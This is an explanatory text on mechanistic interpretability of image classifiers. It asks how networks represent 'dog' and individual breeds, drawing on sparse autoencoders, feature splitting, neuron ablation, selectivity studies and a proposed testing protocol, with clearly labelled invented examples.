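In this geometry, a category has two representations. One is a parent direction, which separates "dog" from "not dog". The other is a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a pyramid, whose corners stand for the breeds. The polytope lies in a subspace with few dimensions. A corgi is the sum of the two:

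corgi = dog + (corgi given dog)

The second term represents what distinguishes corgis from other dogs, so it is meaningful only when "dog" is present. The invented case has this form, with d as the parent and the ends of the three breed parts as the corners of a triangle. If 118 breeds were all equally different from one another, their polytope would need 117 dimensions. Fitting it into fewer dimensions would bring some breeds closer together, which would be reasonable for similar breeds such as Norfolk and Norwich terriers.

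Muchane and colleagues turned this into a two-level autoencoder. The top level is an ordinary TopK dictionary of parents. Each parent j has its own small autoencoder Sⱼ for children, which runs only when the parent is active and allows just one active child:

x̂ = Σ over active parents j of [ zⱼdⱼ + UⱼSⱼ(Vⱼx) ]

Here dⱼ is the parent's direction, Vⱼ projects the activations into the parent's small subspace, and Uⱼ converts the result back. If "dog" is the parent and "corgi" the child, the corgi feature can never be active without the dog feature, which rules out absorption between the two.

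The loss includes the usual reconstruction error plus a tenth of the error from reconstructing with the parents alone, so the parents must be useful on their own. Two smaller penalties discourage overlap between parents and encourage sparsity.

This design doesn't guarantee that "dog" will be the parent. If the top level has enough features to represent beagles, huskies and pugs separately, those parents alone can reconstruct the invented case without error, and the children could represent puppies or poses instead. If "dog" is the parent, the limit of one child per parent means that a photograph of a husky with a pug can activate only one of the two breed features, unless the autoencoder processes each part of the image separately.

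The evidence for the design comes from a language model, Gemma 2 2B. Muchane and colleagues trained their autoencoder on a billion lists of activations that the model produced while processing Wikipedia articles. It reconstructed the activations better than a standard TopK autoencoder, with either 16 or 64 children per parent. Even 64 would be too few for 118 breeds under one dog parent. One parent they found covers marriage, with children for engagement, divorce and marriage itself. The paper uses dogs and corgis to explain the idea, but doesn't report finding them in an image classifier.

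Zaigrajew and colleagues developed a different hierarchical design, a Matryoshka autoencoder, for CLIP. In the usual form of this method, a small dictionary sits inside a larger one and must also reconstruct the activations on its own. If the small dictionary has room for only one dog feature, it reconstructs them best with the dog direction, as in the first row of the table. The larger dictionary can then add the breeds. As with the two-level design, the result depends on the size of the smaller dictionary.

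### Does the dictionary set the level of detail?

If a small dictionary yields a "dog" feature and a larger one yields a "beagle" feature, neither result seems to show which features the network itself uses. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer the most developed reply to this objection in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They propose that representations are sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features, only a few of which are active for any input. They prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of these atoms, starting with the most common.

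Splitting is then temporary. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a parent feature for "pet" and child features for "dog" and "cat". With room for one feature, the dictionary learns mostly the "pet" direction. With room for two, it learns one feature that blends "pet" with "dog" and another that blends "pet" with "cat", and the general "pet" feature disappears. With room for three, the "pet" feature reappears, along with features for "dog" and "cat".

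The dog feature can return when activations vary more than they do in the invented case, where the breed features gave a lower loss even with room for a fourth feature. Every beagle in that case is identical, so one direction fits them all. Suppose the dog part and the breed part vary separately in strength, and one beagle gives d + ½e(beagle). The beagle direction alone leaves a squared error of 1.44, while a dog feature and a beagle feature together leave none. This favors keeping both features when the dictionary allows two to be active at once.

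Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on two models that turn text into lists of numbers, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 features had a close match (similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15%.

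They also saw a parent feature disappear and return. The parent was active for text beginning with "a", and its children for text beginning with "ab", "ap" and so on. The table gives the share of matching texts that activated the parent.

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, a researcher would find a feature for "a" that misses most words beginning with "ab". When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest ones, the dip disappeared, so it seems to have come more from the limit on active features than from dictionary size.

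In ImageNet, "dog" applies to about 118 times as many photographs as any one breed. If the network has an atomic dog feature, the theory therefore predicts that a dictionary will recover it before most breeds, perhaps lose it, and recover it again once the dictionary has enough features and enough of them can be active. If the dog feature never returned, that would be evidence that the network doesn't have a separate one. This could happen in a fully collapsed classifier, which represents "dog" only as the sum of its breeds.

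Even if the theory is right, a child feature that is active only when its parent is active can absorb some of the parent's direction without changing which inputs activate either feature. The photographs that activate a "beagle" feature may therefore be well defined even though the feature's exact direction isn't. The proof also assumes that atomic features exist and that the researcher has allowed a suitable number of active features. About 30% of the directions in the smaller dictionaries had no match in at least one of the larger ones. Peng and colleagues didn't test image classifiers.

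Evidence from vision models is less favourable to large dictionaries. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 features, on CLIP and DINOv2. They compared the features with human labels for photographs of birds, such as the pattern on the breast, and for everyday scenes. They also used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off accordingly.

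Groups of up to three features matched the labels better than single features, as expected if concepts had split across features. With CLIP and the bird photographs, TopK dictionaries matched the labels better as they grew to 2,048 features, but their responses to the edited images were best at small sizes and much worse at larger ones. Matryoshka dictionaries matched the bird labels best with only 256 features. On the edited everyday scenes, they kept improving up to 2,048 features, though they scored lower overall than the other kinds. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

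These results needn't contradict those of Peng and colleagues, who used up to 131,072 features and allowed more of them to be active in the larger dictionaries. Klotz and colleagues mostly kept the number of active features at 32, so their larger dictionaries may have been in the middle stage, where broad features go missing. But they also varied this number and found that moderate values worked best, and nobody has shown that the broad features return in vision models.

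The same test could help distinguish a dog feature from a set of breed features. One perfect dog feature would score 1 on F1 against the label "dog". Three perfect breed features, combined so that an image counts as a dog if any of them is active, would cover only 3 of ImageNet's 118 breeds and score about 0.05. Counting the features needed to match "dog" would therefore show how far the concept had split in that dictionary.

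Choosing the dictionary by an interpretability score doesn't solve the problem. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared standard scores for autoencoders trained on three vision models. The scores didn't correlate with one another or with a new score based on written explanations. For the new score, a language model describes a feature from captions of image patches, and a language model then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other patches. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

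Even this score could fail to distinguish a breed from dogs in general. The test uses five images that strongly activate the feature and five random ones. If the random images came from all of ImageNet, none of the five would show a dog about 53% of the time. In those cases, the description "dog" could predict a beagle feature's activations almost as well as "beagle".

### Breed features spread over many neurons

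If a reliable dictionary contained a feature for every breed, those features would be a family of directions rather than of single neurons, and each direction could involve many neurons. Bozoukov found that features for animal parts in InceptionV1's mixed4d layer typically had 40% to 60% of their weight in one branch, a group of neurons that share a filter size. That branch has 64 of the layer's 528 neurons, so the features are concentrated in a small part of the layer but also draw substantially on the rest.

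A breed feature spread over several neurons rules out a strict family with one neuron per breed, but not a broadly tuned family. In the earlier table for a broadly tuned family, the beagle's activations were 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. A beagle feature pointing in that direction has 54% of its squared weight on the neuron that prefers beagles and the rest on the other three. In the superposition table, a beagle feature has half of its squared weight on each of two neurons. The two features look similar, even though the first comes from a family of dog neurons and the second from neurons that also respond to cats and cars.

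The rows of W₂ help to tell these cases apart. Each column lists the neurons that make up one feature, so each row shows which features include a given neuron. A neuron with large weights for beagles, bassets and other hounds could belong to a broadly tuned family, while one with large weights for beagles, pugs and cars is polysemantic. This comparison requires breed features whose meaning is already clear, and it can still go wrong if the dictionary has split a dog feature among the breeds.

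In the worst case, splitting hides a simple code. Imagine a layer with one neuron that has an activation of 1 for every dog and 118 others that each have an activation of 1 for a single breed. If the dictionary had one feature per neuron, a beagle would take two active features with a total activation of 2. A single feature halfway between the dog neuron and the beagle neuron needs an activation of only 1.41, so an L1 penalty favours 118 such blends, one for each breed. The dictionary would then contain no dog feature, and every breed feature would be spread over two neurons.

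The blends could be detected by their similarity, which is 0.5 for any two of them because they share the dog neuron. Peng and colleagues found a weaker similarity of this kind in one of their text models. Among the features they matched to beginnings with "a", such as "ab" and "ap", the median similarity between two features was 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 features and 0.008 in one of 131,072. If breed features all point in similar directions, that would be a reason to look for a missing dog feature, starting with the tuning curves of the neurons they share.

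## What happens to breed recognition when neurons are removed?

Tuning curves and dictionary features describe what information a layer's activations contain, but they can't show whether the classifier uses that information. A neuron affects the answer only through its outgoing weights. If a neuron has an activation of 5 for every beagle but all its outgoing weights are zero, removing it won't affect how well the classifier recognizes beagles.

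An active neuron can even count against the class that activates it. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, therefore study what neurons contribute to the output instead of how active they are. In the simplest version of their measure,

contribution = activation × (change in the class's score per unit of activation)

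A neuron with an activation of 5 and a slope of −0.4 takes 2 off the beagle score, however reliably beagles activate it.

In real networks, too, a neuron's activity doesn't always show whether the network uses it. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) describes neurons in a vision model whose activations tracked speckle, or grainy image noise. Restoring the activations of 36 such neurons didn't improve the model's reconstruction of the image.

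Ablation tests more directly whether a classifier uses a neuron. A researcher sets the neuron's activation to zero or to its average, leaves the rest of the network unchanged, and runs the classifier again.

### What each code predicts

Suppose a classifier is shown a beagle and assigns a probability of 0.78 to "beagle", 0.17 to all other breeds combined, and 0.05 to everything that isn't a dog. Removing a beagle neuron might lower the beagle score by 3, while removing a generic dog neuron might lower every breed's score by 3. Lowering a score by 3 multiplies its probability by about 0.05, before the network rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

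| Neuron removed (invented) | Beagle | Other breeds | Not a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Beagle neuron | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Generic dog neuron | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Without the beagle neuron, the other breeds are still 3.4 times as probable as non-dogs. Most of the lost probability goes to breeds that look like beagles, because they already had most of the remaining probability. Without the generic neuron, "beagle" is still more probable than the other breeds, but the most probable answers now include non-dogs.

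Removing a neuron should have different effects under the other codes. If the neuron belongs to a broadly tuned family, removing it should lower the scores of several similar breeds by different amounts, so the classifier would more often mistake beagles for breeds that depend less on that neuron. Removing a neuron for drooping ears should make the classifier worse at recognising beagles, retrievers and pugs, and more likely to mistake them for animals with other ears. If a neuron stores beagles, pugs and cars in superposition, removing it should make the classifier worse at recognising cars too. Testing only dogs would miss this effect on cars, so the test has to cover all 1000 classes.

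### Fifty beagles

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher tests a classifier on 50 photographs of beagles, first with neuron A removed, then with neuron A restored and neuron B removed.

| | Called a beagle | Called another breed | Called something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Without neuron A | 10 | 38 | 2 |
| Without neuron B | 15 | 10 | 25 |

Removing neuron A lowers accuracy on beagles from 80% to 20%, and removing neuron B lowers it to 30%. If no other class changed, accuracy over ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would fall by 0.06 percentage points without A and 0.05 without B. The two neurons look similar on both measures.

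Without neuron A, the network still recognises 48 of the 50 animals as dogs, but it names the correct breed for only 21% of those 48, down from 83%. Neuron A therefore helped to separate beagles from other breeds. Without neuron B, the network recognises only 25 of the animals as dogs, so B helped to separate beagles from things that aren't dogs. It names the correct breed for 15 of those 25, or 60%. That is lower than 83%, so B may have carried some breed information too, although 25 photographs allow only a rough estimate.

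This doesn't yet show that B is a generic dog neuron, because removing it might not affect recognition of pugs and huskies. If all 118 breeds lost as many correct answers as beagles did, the network would lose 118 × 25 = 2,950 correct answers, or 5.9 percentage points of overall accuracy. That drop would be easy to notice, but only a breakdown by class would show that it came from dogs.

Totals can also hide how many photographs moved between columns. Without B, the number of photographs classified as another breed rises only from 8 to 10, but the original 8 might all now be classified as non-dogs, and the 10 might all be photographs previously classified as beagles. Comparing the answers for each photograph avoids this problem. It also shows whether the new answer was the network's second choice before the ablation, as one would expect if the neuron had simply supported "beagle".

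Gains on other breeds can completely hide the damage in a network's overall accuracy. A network without its beagle neuron would stop mistaking foxhounds for beagles, so its accuracy on foxhounds might rise as its accuracy on beagles fell. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar effect in an audio model, which became better at recognising country and pop music after researchers removed neurons specific to certain classes.

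### Do selective neurons matter more than others?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether removing a class-selective neuron harms a network more than removing an unselective one. They used a small network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set one neuron at a time to zero and compared the rise in test loss with the neuron's mean selectivity.

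Selective neurons were no more important than others. In the digit network, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective neurons tended to do less damage, but nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Selectivity didn't predict damage in the ImageNet network either. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods that explain a network through its most selective neurons may be misleading.

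Their measure averages over all classes, which limits how important a narrow neuron can appear. If removing a neuron that responds only to beagles made the network misclassify every beagle, its overall accuracy on ImageNet would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. A neuron whose removal lowered accuracy on every class by one percentage point would appear ten times as important. This objection is weaker for CIFAR-10, where failing on one of the ten classes could lower overall accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

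*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, by several of the Network Dissection researchers, made this objection. They removed single neurons from AlexNet and ResNet18 networks, some trained on ImageNet and some on 365 kinds of place, and recorded the change in accuracy for each class. One neuron in the AlexNet trained on places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points.

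However, picking the worst-hit class for each neuron exaggerates the damage. Suppose an ablation turned 2% of answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, at random across classes. With ImageNet's 50 photographs per class, the worst-hit of 1000 classes would typically lose about 9 percentage points by chance. The places data had 200 photographs per class, so chance would account for only about 4 points there, far less than the losses for youth hostels and waterfalls.

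A comparison with random directions also helps guard against this error. The researchers rotated a layer's axes, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. Chance would inflate the measured damage to the worst-hit class whether they removed a random direction or a neuron, but the damage was greater when they removed a neuron. Single neurons therefore mattered more to particular classes than arbitrary mixtures of neurons did.

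The two sets of results are compatible. Removing selective neurons did little damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but the more selective a neuron was, the more its removal tended to reduce accuracy on the class it affected most. Selectivity only partly predicted which class that would be. A classifier trained on the neurons' selectivity for each class picked the correct class for 38% of neurons in new copies of the network, far better than guessing among 365 classes.

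Removing a neuron from a breed classifier might affect a single breed or several breeds that share a visible feature. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a neuron for trade signs on a white background mattered most for recognizing ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which look alike in this one respect but belong to different categories. If a neuron for drooping ears worked the same way, removing it would make the classifier worse at recognizing beagles and bassets, even though the neuron wasn't specific to either breed. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some neurons mattered to most classes, some only to particular classes, and some to none.

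### Removing the neurons a class needs most

Ranking neurons by the damage their removal causes, rather than by their selectivity, shows more clearly how many neurons a class depends on. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this for a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of place. For each kind of place, they ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy on the training photographs. They then removed groups of top-ranked neurons and tested the network on new photographs.

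The four most important neurons for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the effect of removing these and other neurons. The first column gives the accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other places, where guessing would score 50%.

| Neurons removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 places |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Top 4 for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
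| Top 20 for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The same happened for the other places. On average, removing a class's top 20 neurons reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The network thus relied mainly on 20 of its 512 neurons to recognize any one class.

The top four neurons together encode ski resorts by their attributes, and none is specific to ski resorts. Bau and colleagues found that the neurons that best matched a human concept tended to be important to many classes. Similarly, the most important neurons for beagles might respond to long ears, short coats and muzzles, and ablation could show that each one matters even though none is specific to beagles. But Bau and colleagues' score can't show whether the mistakes stay within a related group, because it treats all wrong answers alike.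 Calling a beagle a "basset" would count the same as calling it a "teapot".

### Training a network to do without selectivity

Removing neurons from a finished network shows what that network relies on, but not whether it had to be built that way. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed selectivity during training instead, by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity of the neurons)

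A negative α penalises selective neurons and a positive α rewards them.

In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity (α = −1) reduced its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. On average, a neuron's preferred class activated it about 2.1 times as strongly as the other classes did in the ordinary network, and about 1.6 times as strongly in the penalized one. Average selectivity could fall to 0.12 before accuracy dropped back to its original level. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of about 20. Rewarding selectivity did much more harm, and a strong reward cut the ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%.

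The networks might have moved class information into combinations of neurons, where the penalty didn't apply. To check, Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective weighted sums of neurons. These had also become less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. Breed information near the output could therefore survive in combinations of neurons even in a network without breed neurons.

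These results show that a classifier can do well with few class-selective neurons, but an ordinary classifier may still rely on the ones it has, so removing them could reduce its accuracy. The penalty also applies to generic dog neurons, since they too score as selective when each breed counts as its own class.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the training data. If a beagle neuron helped to organise its layer early in training but is no longer needed, removing it from the finished network would not reveal its earlier role.

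### Experiments that include dog breeds

There are few breed-level results. *Linking in Style* found that changing one neuron in a ResNet-50 could alter an animal's snout in the generated image and change the predicted class. A change in snout length could switch the prediction from one breed to another, but the experiment doesn't show how often the new class was another breed rather than a non-dog.

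Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, searched an Inception V3 trained on ImageNet for directions along which a layer's activations vary a great deal and which also affect a class's score. They found one direction for each of ten dog classes. Most of the maps they show highlight the head, but the beagle map also covers the tail and paws, which they suggest helps to separate beagles from English foxhounds.

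To test such directions across ImageNet, Graziani and colleagues zeroed the weights most involved in them. Removing the five most important directions for each class reduced accuracy on validation photographs from 76.2% to 67.6%, while zeroing random weights reduced it only to 73.4%. The directions therefore contribute to the classifier's accuracy, but these figures average over all classes and don't show how the classifier then labelled beagles. The study also found a direction that responded to both police vans and dogs' chests, and split it into a separate direction for each. Removing the unsplit direction might impair recognition of both, and a researcher who tested only dogs would mistake it for one specific to dogs.

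Melander and colleagues ran the most systematic recent removal experiments. They passed ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs through a ResNet-50 and trained a sparse autoencoder on the neurons' contributions to the network's answer instead of their activations. Each of the autoencoder's features is a group of neurons that tend to influence the answer together. For black widow spiders, removing about 2% of a layer's neurons, chosen from the two best-matching groups, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only a small set of these neurons produced a network that recognised black widows and little else. Eliminating recognition of a class also required removing fewer neurons when the groups were based on contributions than when they were based on activations.

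The method also worked for broader WordNet categories, so it is a promising way to look for a group of "dog" neurons that can be removed. But the main tests compare each target class with a randomly chosen class. If the target were beagles, the other class would be a non-dog about 88% of the time, so a group of generic dog neurons would usually look specific to beagles. Comparing beagles with foxhounds, pugs and teapots would remove this ambiguity.

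Melander and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, ViT-B. In the deeper half of the network, removing the neurons most prominent in a class's activation pattern hurt recognition of that class less than recognition of the randomly chosen comparison class. They suggest that these neurons carry information about the class while suppressing it in the output. A "beagle" feature found in a transformer's activations could therefore be a poor guide to what makes the transformer answer "beagle".

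### Redundant neurons and whole families

Removing a neuron that helps identify a breed can leave the classifier's answer unchanged, because other neurons carry the same information. Suppose three identical beagle neurons each add 2 to the beagle score, and on one photograph "beagle" leads "basset" by 5. Removing one neuron reduces the lead to 3, and removing two reduces it to 1, so the answer is still "beagle". Removing all three reduces the lead to −1, and the answer changes. A researcher who removed each neuron separately and counted only wrong answers would conclude that none of them mattered, but one who recorded the scores would see the lead fall by 2 each time.

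Redundancy of this kind may explain part of the dispute about selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos cite an experiment by Amjad and colleagues in which selectivity seemed unimportant when they removed neurons one at a time, but beneficial when they removed many together. In the places AlexNet, removing the 5 neurons most important to a class lowered performance on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing 10 lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same numbers of random neurons made almost no difference. Redundancy can be much greater in transformers, where each block adds its output to a running total that later blocks receive. Removing all the ordinary neurons of one ViT-B block reduced performance by only about 10%.

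Dropout can build redundancy into a network by switching off random neurons during training, so that the network can't depend too much on any one of them. When the researchers applied it to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing single neurons there did far less damage to individual classes, but removing them from the layer before did more damage than it had without dropout. Some of the class-specific processing had moved to the earlier layer, so a search confined to one layer could have missed it.

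For these reasons, researchers need to remove whole families as well as single neurons. But removing a complete family doesn't show whether the network uses a strict family, with one neuron for each breed, or generic dog neurons. If researchers remove all 118 neurons in a strict family, the network has no evidence left for any dog and classifies dogs as non-dogs, just as it would without the generic neurons. Researchers can tell the two codes apart by removing half of the family, including the beagle neuron. The network should then classify beagles as breeds whose neurons remain, whereas removing generic neurons should make it classify them as non-dogs straight away.

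When a pattern carries "dog", the thing to remove is a direction. If v is a direction of length 1 and a is the list of activations, the new activations are

a′ = a − (v · a)v

When v is the direction of the shared dog part defined earlier, removing it from a pure family of 118 breed neurons reduces the beagle neuron's activation for a beagle by less than 1%, because the shared part is so small. If the layer also has a generic neuron of the same strength, removing v reduces that neuron's activation to zero. If removing this one direction made the classifier treat dogs as non-dogs, that would therefore be evidence for a substantial shared representation, whether one neuron or many carried it.

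Larger removals need better controls, because removing forty neurons of any kind may do some damage. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of audio models, compares each chosen set with 20 random sets that have the same number of neurons in each layer as the chosen set. For the sets with the largest effects, it adds 20 comparison sets whose neurons are active about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones. For dogs, this second control matters most, since dog neurons may be unusually active just because the test photographs show dogs, and removing any equally active neurons might do as much harm.

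### What to put in a removed neuron's place

Setting a neuron to zero can give the next layer a pattern that never occurred in training. In the broadly tuned family described earlier, a beagle's four activations are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose the classifier names the animal whose average pattern is closest. If the first neuron is set to zero, the pattern is 0.57 from the cat's average, 0.59 from the pug's and 0.90 from the beagle's, so the classifier outputs "cat". If the neuron is instead set to 0.48, its average over all five animals, the pattern is 0.42 from the beagle's average, 0.44 from the pug's and 0.68 from the cat's, so the classifier still outputs "beagle". A researcher who used only zeros might wrongly conclude that this neuron responds to dogs in general, when it is tuned to beagles and similar dogs.

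When Morcos and colleagues removed growing numbers of neurons from networks trained on CIFAR-10, replacing activations with their averages did more damage than replacing them with zeros. One possible reason is that many neurons are often at zero, so later layers received that value frequently during training, while a neuron that is usually either off or strongly on may almost never take its average value.

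Activation patching replaces a neuron's activation with its value for another photograph, so the experimenter doesn't have to invent one. The choice of photograph can also make the test more specific. If copying a neuron's activation from a foxhound into a beagle's run changes the answer to "foxhound", the neuron helps to distinguish the two breeds. If copying from a foxhound has no effect but copying from a teapot stops the network from classifying the image as a dog, the neuron encodes something the two breeds share. Patching a single neuron can still produce an unnatural combination of activations, because the other neurons keep their beagle values, so patching a whole family at once is a fairer test of a broadly tuned code.

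## How can one test which code a given classifier uses?

Most of the evidence on dogs and breeds comes from studies with other aims, in different networks and layers. Anyone with a public classifier and ImageNet's validation photographs could test a single layer directly. The protocol below has five steps:

1. Record each neuron's average response to each breed.
2. Measure how well each neuron separates dogs from other animals, and breeds from one another.
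3. Fit probes that may use only a few neurons.
4. Train a dog probe on half the breeds and test it on the rest.
5. Read the next layer's weights.

Ablation can then check whether the classifier relies on the neurons that these steps pick out.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that research on single neurons has relied too heavily on intuition, and ask for clear hypotheses that a result could refute. For dog breeds, that means writing down what each code predicts before looking at any activations.

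### Neurons by breeds

It matters which layer a researcher records and at what point in it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a study of language models, recorded neurons just after the nonlinear function that is applied to each one separately, such as max(0, x). No such function is applied to the running total passed between a transformer's blocks (the residual stream), so there is no reason to expect its individual entries to match features. In a vision transformer, then, the neurons to record are the ones inside a block.

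A convolutional neuron outputs a map of activations, but the map's maximum is usually enough to classify the image. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced each map in AlexNet's conv5 layer with its maximum value, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 43.2% to 41.5%.

ImageNet has 50 validation photographs of each breed, so a researcher can use 25 to pick out promising neurons and the other 25 to fill in the table. If the same photographs were used for both, some neurons would look selective by chance. Among 512 neurons with no preference for beagles, the one with the highest average response to 25 beagle photographs will typically have an average about three standard errors above its true value, and this excess will disappear on new photographs. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* applies the same safeguard to units for faces, bodies and scenes.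 A unit had to respond much more to one category than to every other (t > 7) on one set of images, and the researchers then checked it on an independent set.

The table needs columns for wolves, foxes, cats and the rest of ImageNet as well as dogs, because a neuron that seems to detect beagles might also respond to hunting scenes. In language models, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that distinguished the phrase "social security" almost perfectly from other phrases containing either word, but the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases in a much wider range of text. Other neurons seemed to respond to the names of athletes in one sport, but their average responses to every word showed that most responded to the sport in general, and the apparent hockey neuron seemed to respond to text about Canada.

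Raw counts should accompany the averages. One of the language-model neurons had an F1 score above 0.95 as a detector of paper titles, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section titles, which were too rare in the test sample to affect the score.

The following invented example has six neurons, each either on (1) or off (0), so each number is both an average activation and the share of photographs that turn the neuron on. For photographs of the same kind, the neurons turn on independently of one another. Each breed has the same number of photographs, and there are as many photographs of other animals as of dogs.

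| Neuron | Beagle | Husky | Pug | Poodle | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Neuron 1 looks generic, and neurons 2 to 5 look like a strict breed family. Neuron 6 responds to lawns, and the beagles and huskies in this collection are outdoors more often. One cannot tell from the table that it isn't responding to some feature the two breeds share.

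### Separating dogs and separating breeds

Two numbers summarise each row. Dog separation is the probability that a random dog photograph activates the neuron more than a random photograph of another animal, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a neuron that can't tell them apart and 1 for a perfect dog neuron. For an on-off neuron,

dog separation = 0.5 + (average for dogs − average for other animals) / 2

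Breed share is the part of a neuron's variance among dog photographs that breed explains:

breed share = (variance of the breed averages) / (variance over all dog photographs)

Neuron 2 has breed averages of 0.6, 0, 0 and 0, so its average over all dogs is 0.15. The variance of the breed averages is 0.36/4 − 0.15² = 0.0675. The variance over all dog photographs is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, so the breed share is 0.53.

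| Neuron | Dog separation | Breed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

On a plot with dog separation on the horizontal axis and breed share on the vertical axis, a generic dog neuron lies at the bottom right, and the neurons of a strict breed family lie towards the top left. With 118 breeds instead of four, neuron 2's dog separation would be only 0.503, because it would be off for 117 of them. The neurons of a broadly tuned family lie well above the bottom but further right than those of a strict family, because each responds to many dogs.

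Attribute neurons are more scattered. A neuron for pointed ears could have a dog separation below 0.5 if pointed ears were more common among the other animals than among the dogs, and its breed share would be high because breed largely determines ear shape. Neurons that store dogs in superposition with cars could lie almost anywhere on the plot, because the plot doesn't show their responses to cars. Neuron 6 lies close to the breed family even though it doesn't respond to dogs.

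Breed share has two weaknesses. The first is that small errors lower it sharply when there are many breeds. With 118 breeds, a neuron that is on for 60% of beagles and no other dogs has a breed share of 0.60. If it is also on for 1% of every other breed, the share falls to 0.20, although the neuron is still 60 times as likely to be on for a beagle as for a dog of another breed.

Small samples cause the opposite error. With 25 photographs of each of 118 breeds, a neuron that ignores breed would have an average breed share of about 0.04 by chance. With only five photographs of each, it would be about 0.20.

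### Probes limited to a few neurons

The next step is to train linear probes that use at most k neurons and measure how accuracy grows with k. Choosing the neurons is hard because a layer of 512 has about 290 billion possible sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues compared several methods. The simplest ranks neurons by the difference between their average activations for the two classes. Another trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains, and repeats with fewer each time. For small k, they also used a search that can prove it has found the best set.

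The best probes in the invented layer have the following accuracies on new photographs. The test set for the dog probes contains equal numbers of dogs and other animals. The beagle probe distinguishes beagles from the other three breeds, and its score is the average of its accuracy on beagles and its accuracy on the other breeds.

| k | "Dog" | "Dog", if neuron 1 didn't exist | "Beagle" |
|---|---|---|---|
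| 1 | 90.0% | 57.5% | 80% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 65.0% | 80% |
| 3 | 91.5% | 72.5% | 84% |
| 4 | 92.3% | 80.0% | 86% |
| 5 | 93.0% | 80.0% | 88% |

The "dog" curve starts high and is nearly flat, which is what one generic neuron produces. Without neuron 1, each of the four breed neurons added to the probe raises accuracy by 7.5 points. With 118 breeds, each breed neuron would add only about a quarter of a point.

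A slow rise doesn't by itself identify a breed family. Gurnee and colleagues point out that one would also expect weak single neurons and a strong combination from superposition or from a composition of attributes. In their example of a family, a model might represent athletes by adding up neurons for particular kinds of athlete. Only one of those neurons would be on for any athlete, whereas superposition turns on several together. No dog turns on more than one of neurons 2 to 5, as expected of a family.

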